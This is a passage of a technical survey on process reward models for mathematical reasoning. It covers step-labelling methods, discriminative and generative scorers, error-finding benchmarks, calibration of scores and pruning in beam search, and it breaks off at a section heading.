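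$$r_t = \log \pi_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(s_t \mid s_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the trained model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference. These rewards add up to a score for the whole solution, and training compares that total with the final-answer label. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, object that adding up the rewards spreads credit evenly over the steps, whichever of them caused the failure.

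Jia and colleagues start from the idea that a solution is wrong if any of its steps is wrong. Let $p_t$ be the scorer's estimate of the probability that the prefix up to step $t$ contains an error. They therefore trained with the largest $p_t$ as the estimate for the whole trace, but the scorer soon turned into an outcome model, with meaningful scores only at the last step. The final prefix contains the whole solution, so the scorer could fit every label from that prefix and ignore the earlier ones.

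Their remedy is a weighted average that favours the steps most likely to be wrong:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_{t} w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}.$$

If three prefixes have error estimates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the trace estimate is 0.76 at α = 0.2, close to the maximum of 0.8, and 0.45 at α = 1, nearer the plain average of 0.33. Every step keeps some weight, so the early ones still affect training.

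Jia and colleagues compared this method with five others. They used each method to train scorers from two base models and averaged best-of-N accuracy over three generators and three sample sizes. PQM, in the second row, trains the scorer to rank steps within a trace, and SCAN cleans up rollout labels using the generator's own confidence.

| Method | F1, 3-billion-parameter scorer | F1, 7-billion-parameter scorer | Best-of-N accuracy (%), 7-billion-parameter scorer |
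|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 37.6 | 40.2 | 55.2 |
| PQM | 30.2 | 38.1 | 52.0 |
| Implicit rewards | 30.9 | 32.5 | 49.6 |
| OmegaPRM | 25.3 | 30.8 | 46.1 |
| SCAN | 25.9 | 29.1 | 54.2 |
| Math-Shepherd | 21.8 | 27.8 | 53.8 |

Plain rollout labels ranked last at finding errors but third at choosing solutions. Zhang and colleagues found a similar reversal in their comparison. Majority voting, which uses no scorer, scored 50.2 in the last column, higher than two of the methods.

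The weakest-link method needs a good setting for α. The researchers chose theirs on one of the four parts of ProcessBench, although the scorer also had the highest average score on the other three. On a different dataset and base model, the best setting was 0.2 instead of 1, and the method nearly matched a scorer trained on human step labels. The method also assumes that a right answer implies sound steps, which isn't always true.

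Likelihoods offer a way to label individual steps without rollouts. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, measure how much a step raises a model's probability of the right answer A, then subtract the average rise for M plausible wrong answers $\tilde{A}_m$:

$$r = \log\frac{p(A \mid q, s)}{p(A \mid q)} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q, s)}{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q)}.$$

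Here q is the problem and s is the step. The subtraction matters because some text makes every answer more likely. A step such as "the result is therefore a whole number" might raise the log-probability of the right answer by 0.8 and that of the wrong whole numbers by 0.7, so its score is only 0.1. The trained scorer ranked right steps above wrong ones 77% of the time with the subtraction and 42% without it, where chance is 50%.

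The model only evaluates a few given answers, so labelling took 84% less time and 98% fewer generated tokens than 8 rollouts per step. F1 rose from 27.7 with rollout labels to 34.6. Measurements were noisy for early steps, so Lee and colleagues also tried rollouts for the first step and likelihoods for the rest. This raised F1 to 36.8 and took 70% less time than full rollouts. Labels based on Setlur and colleagues' formula gave a similar F1 (36.6) but needed more than twice as many tokens as ordinary rollouts.

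These scores are all well below those from human or filtered labels, but the experiments used small base models and 80,000 traces. The method needs known answers, unlike Rahman and colleagues' voting judge, but it is attractive when a builder has those answers and little computing power.

### Scores from a number or from a written critique

A *discriminative* PRM outputs a number directly. Zhang and colleagues took a language model and replaced the layer that predicts the next word with a small network that returns one value. The model reads the problem and the whole trace in a single pass, and the network produces a score $r_t$ at the last token of each step. Training adjusts the scores towards the labels $y_t$ with one of two losses:

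$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\sum_t \big[y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\big], \qquad L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_t (r_t - y_t)^2.$$

Zhang and colleagues used cross-entropy (CE) for hard labels and squared error (MSE) for soft ones. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes far more than squared error does. If the label is 1 and the score is 0.01, cross-entropy adds 4.6 to the loss, while squared error adds 0.98. A wrong label on a step the scorer got right therefore affects training more under cross-entropy.

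For any prefix, both losses are smallest when the score equals the average label. With soft labels, an ideal scorer therefore outputs the value V. With hard labels from 8 rollouts, it outputs 1 − (1 − V)^8, the chance that at least one of 8 attempts succeeds, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to a value of only about 0.08. The right threshold for a downloaded PRM therefore depends on which labels it was trained on.

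Pisano and Navigli found that squared error can also work well with human labels. The Qwen team's classifier, which treats PRM800K's neutral steps as positive, scored 56.5, while a regressor that kept neutral as a separate grade scored 60.6 with the same base model and dataset. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' preference for hard labels, because a human "neutral" describes the step, whereas a soft rollout label of 0.5 may only mean that the problem is hard.

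Part of the regressor's gain came from flagging more steps. On the hardest problems, its accuracy on flawed solutions rose from 30% to 50%, but on flawless ones it fell from 86% to 57%. The regressor could therefore easily be the worse choice for pruning a search, despite its higher score.

A *generative* PRM keeps the ability to write. In the simplest version, the model reads a step $a_t$ after the prefix $s_t$ and the score is its probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the step is correct. A fuller version first writes a critique $v_t$ of the step and then gives the verdict:

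$$r_t = p(\text{Yes} \mid s_t, a_t, v_{1:t}).$$

Critiques vary from sample to sample, so a builder can draw several and average the scores. *GenPRM* also has the model write a short program to check the step, runs it, and gives the model the output before it judges the step. Most of the benefit came from the critique. With 8 samples, F1 was 79.3 with the critique alone and 80.5 with the program's output added.

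The table compares scorers of both kinds on ProcessBench.

| Scorer | What it writes | Training examples | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 7B, human labels | nothing | 264,000 | 56.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 7B, filtered labels | nothing | 344,000 or 1.5 million | 73.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 72B, filtered labels | nothing | 344,000 or 1.5 million | 78.3 |
| *GenPRM*, 7B | verdict | 23,000 | 60.0 |
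| *GenPRM*, 7B | one critique per step | 23,000 | 75.2 |
| *GenPRM*, 7B | eight critiques per step | 23,000 | 80.5 |
| Rahman and colleagues, 14B | verdicts | 63,000 | 67.5 |
| Rahman and colleagues, 14B | one critique per step | 63,000 | 65.7 |

(B stands for billions of parameters. *GenPRM* gives the smaller figure for the size of the Qwen training set, and Xie and colleagues give the larger.)

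Generative scorers can learn from few labels. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model that already reasoned at length, using 1% of the labels in PRM800K. The resulting scorer beat discriminative scorers trained on the full dataset by 8% on a set of graduate-level science questions and by 4.5% on programming problems. In the 2025 preprint, the 14-billion-parameter version learned from either 8,000 step labels or 1,000 synthetic examples.

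A small training set can still take a lot of computation to make. For its 23,000 examples, *GenPRM* sampled up to 2,048 solutions per problem, ran dozens of rollouts per step, and had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model write the critiques. It then discarded about half of the candidates because the rollout labels and a judge disagreed.

Critiques don't always help, as Rahman and colleagues' scorer did slightly worse when it wrote them, whichever labelling method they used. The base model may explain the difference. *GenPRM* and Khalifa and colleagues started from models already trained to reason at length, while Rahman and colleagues taught an ordinary instruction-following model to imitate critiques.

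The larger difference is in inference compute. For a trace of 150 steps with 30 tokens each, a discriminative PRM processes the 4,500 tokens once and generates none. If a critique takes 200 tokens, a generative PRM generates 30,000 tokens to check the same trace, or 240,000 with eight critiques per step. *GenPRM* reports that, on one set of competition problems, sampling more solutions and taking a majority vote worked better under a small token budget, and using the tokens for critiques worked better only under a large one.

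OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model released in 2024, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench when simply prompted as a judge, higher than any trained scorer in the table. A builder with access to a strong current model may therefore not need to train a generative PRM. The reason to train one is that it can be small enough to run at every step, and this reason is even stronger for a discriminative PRM.

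### Traces that correct themselves

Most of these labels stop at the first error, as PRM800K's do. Zhang and colleagues removed every step after the first one labelled 0, reasoning that later steps no longer matter. This was reasonable for short solutions, which rarely recover after an error. But models that reason at length often produce correct steps after wrong ones, and a scorer labelled this way is trained on almost no examples of them.

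*Beyond the First Error* measured the damage with two sets of solutions that all end in the right answer. In one set every step is correct, and in the other the model makes a mistake and fixes it. The Qwen scorer accepted 98% of the first set and 88% of the second. The acceptance rate fell from 93% to 59% for Skywork's PRM and from 79% to 27% for Math-Shepherd's.

The paper fixes this with two rules for the judge that labels the steps. The judge marks a step wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, even if its own algebra is correct (*error propagation*). It marks a step right if it corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach (*error cessation*). In the earlier four-step trace with a repaired sign error, labelling that stops at the first error gives 1, 0 and leaves the last two steps unlabelled. The new rules give 1, 0, 1, 1, so the scorer learns to recognize repairs.

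A PRM trained on 1.7 million examples labelled this way picked a correct solution from 64 candidates on 81.6% of problems in a standard mathematics test, compared with 77.8% for the best existing scorer. The lead was narrower when it chose among 8 candidates at each step of a search (75.0% against 74.0%). When the new labels and rollout labels were compared on the same solutions, with about a million steps, best-of-64 selection scored 78.6% with the new labels and 76.0% with rollout labels.

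Xie and colleagues keep the rollouts and correct what they count. A language model reads each successful rollout and decides whether it reached the answer by explicitly revising the step in question. If so, the rollout counts as a failure for that step:

$$y_t = \max_k\, \mathbb{1}[a_k = a^*]\,\big(1 - \text{Reflect}_{k,t}\big),$$

where $\text{Reflect}_{k,t}$ is 1 if rollout k corrects step t. Suppose one of 8 rollouts succeeds after a sign error, and only because it finds and fixes the sign. The ordinary hard label is 1, and the corrected label is 0.

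This *reflection-aware relabelling* raised agreement with human labels to 67–71%, depending on the rollout model and the judge. The trained scorer improved much more, from an F1 of 30.4 to 44.3. The relabelling can't help valid steps whose rollouts all failed, so Xie and colleagues added a second stage. The scorer re-evaluates its training data, replaces any label that differs from its score by more than a set amount, and is then retrained. After several rounds, F1 reached 57.4. The risk is that any consistent bias in the scorer will carry over into the labels.

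Relabelling suits a scorer of correctness but not one of value, which should count the generator's chance of repairing an error.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, build recovery into the scorer itself. At any point the reasoning is either valid or contains an unresolved error. For each step the scorer predicts a *break* probability $\alpha_t$, that the step spoils valid reasoning, and a *repair* probability $\beta_t$, that it fixes an existing error. The probability that the reasoning is valid after step t is then

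$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t, \qquad p_0 = 1.$$

In the four-step trace, suppose the sign error has a break probability of 0.9, the repair step has a repair probability of 0.8, and all other break and repair probabilities are zero. The score falls from 1 to 0.10 at the error and rises to 0.82 at the repair. If the repair probability were fixed at zero, the score would stay at 0.10 to the end.

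Linking the steps also lets the scorer learn from both human labels, which train $p_t$ at individual steps, and final-answer labels, which train its last value. Since that value depends on every earlier break and repair, the final-answer labels also adjust the earlier predictions. Gan and colleagues used a fifth of PRM800K and three times as many examples with only final-answer labels. PRM800K contains few steps after a first error, so the scorer must learn to predict repairs mainly from the final-answer labels.

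They tested the scorer on two mathematics benchmarks, using beam searches that kept four prefixes at a time. The search solved an average of 71.9% of problems with a 4-billion-parameter scorer, 66.3% with Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM, and 63.8% with a 1.7-billion-parameter version of the scorer. The fairest test of the method itself is a comparison with a 4-billion-parameter scorer that learned from both kinds of label without linking the steps. That scorer averaged 68.9%.

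Removing the repair probability lowered beam search performance by 3.3 points. Preventing the final-answer labels from adjusting earlier steps lowered it by 6.7 points, so most of the benefit may come from the extra training signal and less from modelling repairs. The scorer is also weaker at locating errors than at guiding a search. Its ProcessBench F1 was 65.8, compared with 73.5 for the Qwen PRM.

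### From step scores to one trace score

Besides the product and the minimum, a builder can combine the step scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$ by taking the last score or the mean. The table shows all four rules applied to the trace with a repaired sign error. The third column uses the values after each step (0.40, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.95), and the last column uses correctness labels that allow for repair (1, 0, 1 and 1).

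| Rule | Formula | From values | From correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | $r_n$ | 0.95 | 1 |
| Minimum | $\min_t r_t$ | 0.10 | 0 |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t r_t$ | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Product | $\prod_t r_t$ | 0.027 | 0 |

The same trace can score high or low depending on how its step scores are combined, so the rule for combining them has to fit the labels. If the scores are values, the last one already estimates the chance that the finished trace is right. Multiplying them is a mistake because each value already takes the earlier steps into account, so the product repeatedly penalises this trace for a difficulty that later steps resolved. If the scores are probabilities that individual steps are correct, the product or the minimum is the natural choice, since one uncorrected error invalidates a proof. This matches Zhang and colleagues' experiments, in which the last score worked best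 for scorers trained on rollouts, and the product and minimum worked better for those trained on judge or human labels.

This division does not hold when a trace repairs its own error. The product and the minimum both reject the trace above even with perfect correctness labels, because they treat a repaired error the same as one that remains. *Beyond the First Error* and Gan and colleagues use the last score for this or a similar reason, since their scorers are trained to recover after a repair. The mean penalizes a single error less, but it can hide a fatal mistake in a long trace. For example, nineteen correct steps scored 1 and one uncorrected error scored 0 average 0.95.

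## Testing and calibrating the scorer

A scorer should pass stricter tests before discarding prefixes than before ranking finished traces. Public benchmarks are a good place to start because they measure how well a scorer finds errors. But to learn how often it discards good prefixes from their own generator, builders need to test it on their own problems.

### Benchmarks for finding errors

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which became the standard test, contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems ranging from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions. The scorer has to identify the first wrong step, or indicate that there is none. Steps after the first error don't count, because it is debatable whether they are correct. If a solution gets x = 2 where x should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but still not lead to the right answer.

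Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics labelled the solutions, and a solution stayed in the benchmark only if three of at most five annotators agreed. This rule removed about 30% of the solutions, so the benchmark probably underrepresents the steps that are hardest to judge.

The F1 score used in the earlier comparisons is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_{\text{flawed}}\,a_{\text{correct}}}{a_{\text{flawed}} + a_{\text{correct}}}.$$

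Here $a_{\text{flawed}}$ is the share of flawed solutions in which the scorer finds the exact first error, and $a_{\text{correct}}$ is the share of correct solutions that it accepts in full. If these are 30% and 90%, the F1 is 45, below their arithmetic mean of 60. A scorer that accepts every solution gets an F1 of 0 because it finds no errors.

Two scorers with similar F1 can perform very differently when used for pruning. On the OlympiadBench part, Zhang and colleagues report an F1 of 57.8 for QwQ-32B-Preview, a general reasoning model, and 54.6 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. QwQ found 61% of the errors but rejected 45% of the correct solutions, while Qwen2.5 found only 39% of the errors and rejected 7% of the correct solutions. Qwen2.5 would be much safer for a pruning search, despite its lower F1. A builder should therefore check a scorer's accuracy on incorrect solutions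 and on correct ones separately.

The accuracies also depend on the threshold. For some PRMs that output a number, Zheng and colleagues chose whichever threshold gave the best F1 on the grade-school problems, while Gan and colleagues fixed theirs at 0.5. A pruning loop may use a different threshold. Zheng and colleagues also used a language model to divide all the solutions into more evenly sized steps, so a scorer may do worse in deployment if it receives raw text split at blank lines.

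Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* to test for particular kinds of flaw. They took fully correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rewrite them to include a contradiction, a missing condition, a redundant step or another defect. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels in nine categories. Its score combines performance on right and wrong steps, and random guessing scores 50. Human testers scored 83.8, the best models 68.8 and the best trained PRM 68.2.

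Anyone who wants to delete steps needs a scorer that can spot redundant ones. The 14 open PRMs averaged 50.5 at this, about the same as guessing, which we should expect of scorers trained on correctness. The best prompted model scored 68.5.

Several PRMs also approved nearly every step. One accepted 95.5% of correct steps but rejected only 21.2% of incorrect ones. The PRMs tended to miss errors near the start of a solution more often than later ones, while the proprietary general models did about equally well throughout. In a search, missing an early error lets the generator keep extending a bad branch.

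Errors that a model inserts on request may not resemble the ones that generators make on their own. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Hard2Verify*, a benchmark released in October 2025 that uses only natural errors. They gave 80 recent olympiad-level problems to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which were among the strongest models at the time, and kept 200 of the solutions. Human experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps in these solutions. Most of the problems are open-ended, so a scorer can't rely on remembering the answer. Under the strict labelling rules, a step counts as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake or uses a theorem without showing that it applies.

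Weak scorers passed almost every step. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. A 36-billion-parameter open model accepted the step.

### Trained scorers against general models

The table gives F1 for finding the first error on both benchmarks. Dashes mark missing scores.

| Scorer | Kind | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | general | – | 69.7 |
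| gpt-oss-120B | general | – | 60.6 |
| o1-mini | general | 87.9 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | trained PRM | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | trained PRM | 73.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 72B | general | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | general | 58.0 | 2.5 |

General models that reason at length do best on both tests. The 72-billion-parameter PRM still beats the general Qwen model of the same size and generation on both, so training a scorer does help, though less than the move to reasoning models did.

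The Hard2Verify scores date from October 2025, and general models have improved a lot since then, so the best of them would probably score higher now. Trained PRMs seem to have improved more slowly. In September 2026, Gan and colleagues found that a Qwen PRM released in January 2025 still had the best overall ProcessBench result among the PRMs they tested, although their own scorer beat it by 4.2% on the MATH part.

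How a builder uses a general model also affects the result. GPT-5's F1 rose from 69.7 to 75.7 when Pandit and colleagues had it label every step and took the first one it marked as wrong, instead of asking it directly for the first error. Several weaker models did worse this way. Longer reasoning also helped gpt-oss-120B, whose score for labelling individual steps rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. A majority vote over up to 16 quick judgements from the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference, although voting had clearly improved the labels from Rahman and colleagues' judge on easier problems.

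The share of errors a scorer catches also depends on which model wrote the traces. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both caught the smallest share in Gemini's solutions and the largest in those of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three generators. A scorer's results on one model's traces may therefore poorly predict its results on another's.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *PRIME* that general models also lead in science and engineering. Their 2,530 test cases are whole solutions to college-level problems, and a judge must decide whether both the derivation and the answer are right. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the expert labels 88.6% of the time, compared with 74.3% for the best specialised verifier. The gap was widest on lucky guesses, where a faulty derivation ends in the right answer. gpt-oss-120B judged 45.9% of these correctly, and CompassVerifier, a specialised model, 4.7%. But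 the specialised models in this test were built mainly to compare final answers, so the result is weak evidence about PRMs trained on steps.

A strong general model is the better choice for offline testing and occasional difficult decisions, even when a small trained PRM scores every step in the loop.

### What best-of-N accuracy leaves out

Many papers evaluate a PRM by the accuracy of the answers it selects from N traces. Zhang and colleagues argue that this can reward the wrong behaviour, because a trace can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Among ProcessBench solutions with correct answers, the share containing an error is 3.5% for grade-school problems, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, the hardest subset.

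Suppose that only one of eight traces has the right answer, and only because two errors cancelled out. A perfect judge of reasoning would reject all eight and have no reason to prefer that one, while a scorer that only checks whether the answer looks plausible may pick it and be counted as correct.

Most PRMs often miss a flawed step when the final answer is right. Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs on the 521 ProcessBench solutions of this kind. Averaged over the benchmark's four parts, Math-Shepherd's PRM identified the error in 13.9% of them, and the PRM trained on human labels did so in 38.2%. Only the two PRMs that the team released identified it in more than half, at 53.9% and 58.1%.

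The researchers also found that, for four of the PRMs, more than 40% of traces had their lowest score at the final step, which usually states the answer. The lowest score largely determines the ranking when a builder combines step scores by minimum or product, so these PRMs were working much like outcome models. Some of this is reasonable for a PRM that estimates value, because a trace with a wrong final answer has a value of zero. It is still a bad sign for pruning, where the scorer has to detect problems long before the answer appears.

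Best-of-N results also separate scorers poorly. Song and colleagues compared seven PRMs on both PRMBench and best-of-8 selection. The PRMs' best-of-8 accuracies ranged only from 72.7% to 75.1%, while their PRMBench scores ranged from 47.0 to 65.5. Math-Shepherd's PRM had the lowest PRMBench score but the second-highest best-of-8 accuracy. The rank correlation between the two tests was −0.05, which means they ranked only about half the pairs of PRMs in the same order.

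Best-of-N accuracy is still the right measure for a builder who only wants to choose among finished traces. It is best compared with the accuracy of a majority vote and the share of problems with at least one right answer in the pool. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with eight traces per problem, these were 66.2% and 74.7%. The released 7-billion-parameter PRM reached 67.6% and the 72-billion-parameter one 69.3%, so they achieved about 16% and 36% of the possible improvement over voting.

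Results on the two kinds of test can move in opposite directions. *SAPO* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) trained a half-billion-parameter generator and its scorer together over several rounds. As training went on, best-of-N accuracy with at least 50 traces per problem fell for every scorer compared, while the PRMs became steadily better at judging individual steps.

Chen and colleagues conclude that best-of-N is an unreliable test of a PRM, but their experiment can't fully establish this. GPT-4o supplied the step labels, and the researchers removed solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, which are the cases that expose a scorer that tolerates bad steps. The traces also came from the model's own sampling, so changes in the generator may explain part of the fall. A builder who wanted to select traces would also have ended up with a worse scorer, regardless of its step accuracy.

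### Whether 0.6 means 60%

Finding errors requires telling good steps from bad ones. A search that drops every prefix scored below 0.3 also depends on the score's exact value. If the score is supposed to be the chance of reaching the right answer, then about 60% of continuations from prefixes scored 0.6 should succeed.

There are two common measures of how far a scorer is from this. Let $\hat p_i$ be the score of prefix i and $y_i$ its observed success, either 0 or 1 for a single continuation or the share of successes among several. The *Brier score* is the average squared error:

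$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat p_i - y_i)^2.$$

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the scores into bins, such as 0.5 to 0.6, and compares the average score $\bar p_b$ in each bin b with the average success rate $\bar y_b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of prefixes in the bin. If 100 prefixes score about 0.8 and half of their continuations succeed, that bin has a gap of 0.3.

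A low ECE alone is no reason to trust a scorer. Suppose half of the prefixes always succeed and half always fail. A scorer that returns 0.5 for everything has an ECE of 0 but can't help a search. A scorer that returns 0.9 for the good prefixes and 0.1 for the bad ones separates them perfectly but has an ECE of 0.1. The second scorer has the better Brier score, 0.01 compared with 0.25 for the first, where lower is better. However, when outcomes are random, even a perfectly calibrated scorer usually has a Brier score above zero, so a builder needs both metrics.

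In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) measured the calibration of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM with six generators. They used 500 problems from MATH, which resemble the PRM's training data, and 60 harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The PRM consistently overestimated the chance of success. The table shows its ECE for three of the generators, before and after the researchers' correction.

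| Generator | MATH, before | MATH, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

Park and colleagues conclude that the overestimation is worst for weak generators and for hard, unfamiliar problems. In the table, it is clearly worse on hard problems for the two stronger generators. It is also worse for weak generators on MATH, but this pattern reverses on AIME, where the error is largest for R1-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length. Perhaps the small Llama model's attempts at AIME problems are so poor that even a PRM that tends to overestimate gives them low scores.

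Overestimates are likely for two reasons. The PRM isn't told which generator will finish the solution, so it gives the same text the same score whether the generator is weak or strong. It was also trained on filtered hard labels, which are meant to measure correctness and can be high even where the probability of success is low. Much of what looks like overconfidence may therefore come from reading a correctness score as a probability of success.

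### Correcting the scores

The usual corrections apply one fixed function to every score. *Temperature scaling* divides the model's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. *Isotonic regression* fits a curve that never decreases, and *histogram binning* replaces each score with the success rate of its bin. These methods work when the scores are wrong by a similar amount across problems, and they often helped with weak generators. They typically failed on AIME, because a 0.8 on an easy algebra problem and a 0.8 on an AIME problem need different corrections.

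Park and colleagues instead fine-tuned the PRM itself, which can read the problem. They took 500 MATH training problems, had the generator write eight solutions to each, and sampled eight rollouts from every prefix. They used the share of successful rollouts, $\tilde p$, as the training target. They also changed the PRM to output the 10%, 50% and 90% *quantiles* of the success rate instead of a single score. If the 10% quantile is 0.3, the success rate should be below 0.3 for only about one in ten such prefixes.

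For each quantile β, training minimises

$$L_\beta = \beta\,\max(0,\ \tilde p - \hat r) + (1-\beta)\,\max(0,\ \hat r - \tilde p),$$

where $\hat r$ is the prediction. At β = 0.1, an overestimate costs nine times as much as an equally large underestimate. If the observed rate is 0.5, a prediction of 0.7 costs 0.18 and a prediction of 0.3 costs 0.02. The model therefore learns to return a cautious number, and more so when the prefix is hard to read.

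Noise in the targets adds to the caution. If a prefix has a true value of 0.3, 8 rollouts produce no successes about 6% of the time and at most one about 26% of the time. The 10% quantile of the observed rate is therefore 1/8, even when the true value is known exactly. More rollouts per prefix would bring this quantile closer to 0.3. The correction is specific to one generator, so changing generators requires new rollouts.

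### Choosing how many samples to draw

Calibrated scores can tell a builder how much computation a problem needs. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all N attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. To get at least one success with probability C, we need $(1-p)^N \le 1-C$, which gives

$$N \ge \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

If C = 0.95 and the true p is 0.3, the formula gives 8.4, so the builder needs 9 samples. If the scorer returns 0.6 for the same prefix, the formula gives 3.3, and the builder draws 4. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Even the 76% figure assumes that the system can always recognise the successful attempt.

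A cautious estimate can also waste samples. With the noisy lower estimate of 1/8 from above, the builder would draw 23 when 9 would be enough.

Park and colleagues call this method *instance-adaptive scaling*. They tested it on best-of-N selection with C = 0.99, the 10% quantile and a limit of 64 samples. With uncorrected scores, the rule drew about one sample per MATH problem for every generator. The formula gives one sample only when p is at least 0.99, so the PRM, which scores correctness, must have rated nearly every problem as almost certain to be solved before the generator had written anything that could be wrong.

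On MATH, the smallest Llama model solved 47.6% of problems with a fixed 64 samples but only 22.8% with the uncorrected rule, hardly better than with a single attempt. With calibrated scores, it solved 46.2% using about 41 samples on average. The reduction in samples was larger for Qwen-2.5-7B, which scored 83.7% with 15 samples, compared with 85.4% with 64. On AIME, the calibrated rule used more than 90% of the full sample budget for every generator.

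The same formula can set the width of a beam search. Suppose each surviving prefix gets 8 continuations and C is 0.99. If the best prefix has a lower estimate of 0.5, the formula gives 7 samples, so the search can keep that prefix alone. If the two best prefixes both have lower estimates of 0.3, it gives 13 samples, so the search must keep both. An inflated score narrows the beam too early. One version of this method uses calibrated scores, fixes the number of prefixes, and varies the number of continuations. It raised R1-Qwen-7B's accuracy on MATH from 82.8% to 87.4% with 37% of the generations.

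Miscalibration does less damage when the scorer only ranks candidates for one problem. Suppose three prefixes have true values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and the scorer returns 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The third still ranks highest, so a search that keeps only the best prefix chooses correctly. But a threshold of 0.5 keeps all three, and the sample-size rule draws too few samples from each. In their best-of-N experiments, Park and colleagues accordingly used calibrated scores to set the budget and the original scores to choose the answer.

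A miscalibrated PRM still ranks prefixes correctly only if its errors preserve their order. For example, a PRM that overrates long prefixes more than short ones can rank a long, hopeless prefix above a short, promising one. Comparing scores across problems is even riskier, because the PRM tends to overrate prefixes most on hard problems. A system that shares one sampling budget among many problems could easily give the hard ones too few samples.

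### Counting false prunes

The most direct test of the scorer is to complete the prefixes that the search discarded. The builder runs the search on problems with known answers, saves every discarded prefix, and has the same generator complete a random sample of them several times each. Any prefix that reaches the right answer at least once counts as a false prune. The test needs the same kind of rollouts that Park and colleagues collected for calibration.

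The numbers in this example are invented. A search on 500 problems drops every prefix that scores below 0.3. It discards 20,000 prefixes and solves 350 problems. The builder draws 200 of the discarded prefixes and samples 16 rollouts from each, or 3,200 in total.

| Where the search dropped the prefix | Prefixes sampled | At least one right answer | False-prune rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1–5 | 80 | 20 | 25% |
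| Steps 6–15 | 70 | 7 | 10% |
| Step 16 or later | 50 | 3 | 6% |
| All | 200 | 30 | 15% |

The overall false-prune rate is 15%, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Two thirds of the false prunes happened in the first five steps, so the builder might switch pruning off until step 6. The builder can also use the scores of the sampled prefixes to estimate the effect of a lower threshold. If 21 of the 30 false prunes but only 35 of all 200 discarded prefixes scored between 0.2 and 0.3, a threshold of 0.2 would have prevented 70% of the false prunes while keeping under a fifth of the discarded prefixes.

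Sixteen rollouts will miss some false prunes, since a prefix with a value of 0.05 produces at least one success only 56% of the time. But a prefix that succeeds once in 16 attempts may not have been worth keeping. It helps to also complete a sample of the *surviving* prefixes from the same problems and steps. If 45% of continuations succeed from survivors and 4% from discarded prefixes, the scorer is separating good prefixes from bad ones. If the figures are 25% and 20%, it is pruning almost at random.

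A false prune also does no harm to accuracy if another branch solves the problem. The builder should therefore look separately at the 150 problems that the search failed to solve. Suppose that running 16 rollouts from each of four discarded prefixes per problem produces a right answer on 24 of them. Pruning would then seem to lower accuracy by about 5 percentage points, but the audit also gave each problem 64 extra attempts, which would have solved some of them even without the discarded prefixes. If 64 fresh attempts from the beginning solve 20 of the 150, most of the apparent loss comes from the extra sampling rather than the scorer's mistakes.

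The audit counts right answers, so a lucky guess can be recorded as a false prune. About half of the right answers in the hardest part of ProcessBench came with faulty reasoning, so on olympiad-level problems the builder should have a strong general model check the successful rollouts before counting them.

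## Pruning partial solutions during search

Most searches that prune with step scores are versions of beam search. The basic version keeps K prefixes alive and samples M continuations from each:

1. Sample K × M first steps from the problem.
2. Score every candidate prefix with the PRM.
3. Keep the K highest-scoring prefixes and discard the rest.
4. Sample M next steps from each surviving prefix.
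5. Go back to 2 until every surviving trace has ended or the search reaches its length limit, then return one finished trace.

Methods differ in how they choose the final trace. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) selects the trace with the highest accumulated score, while *From Correctness to Utility* (2026) ranks PRM-scored traces by their lowest step score.

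### The cost of one round

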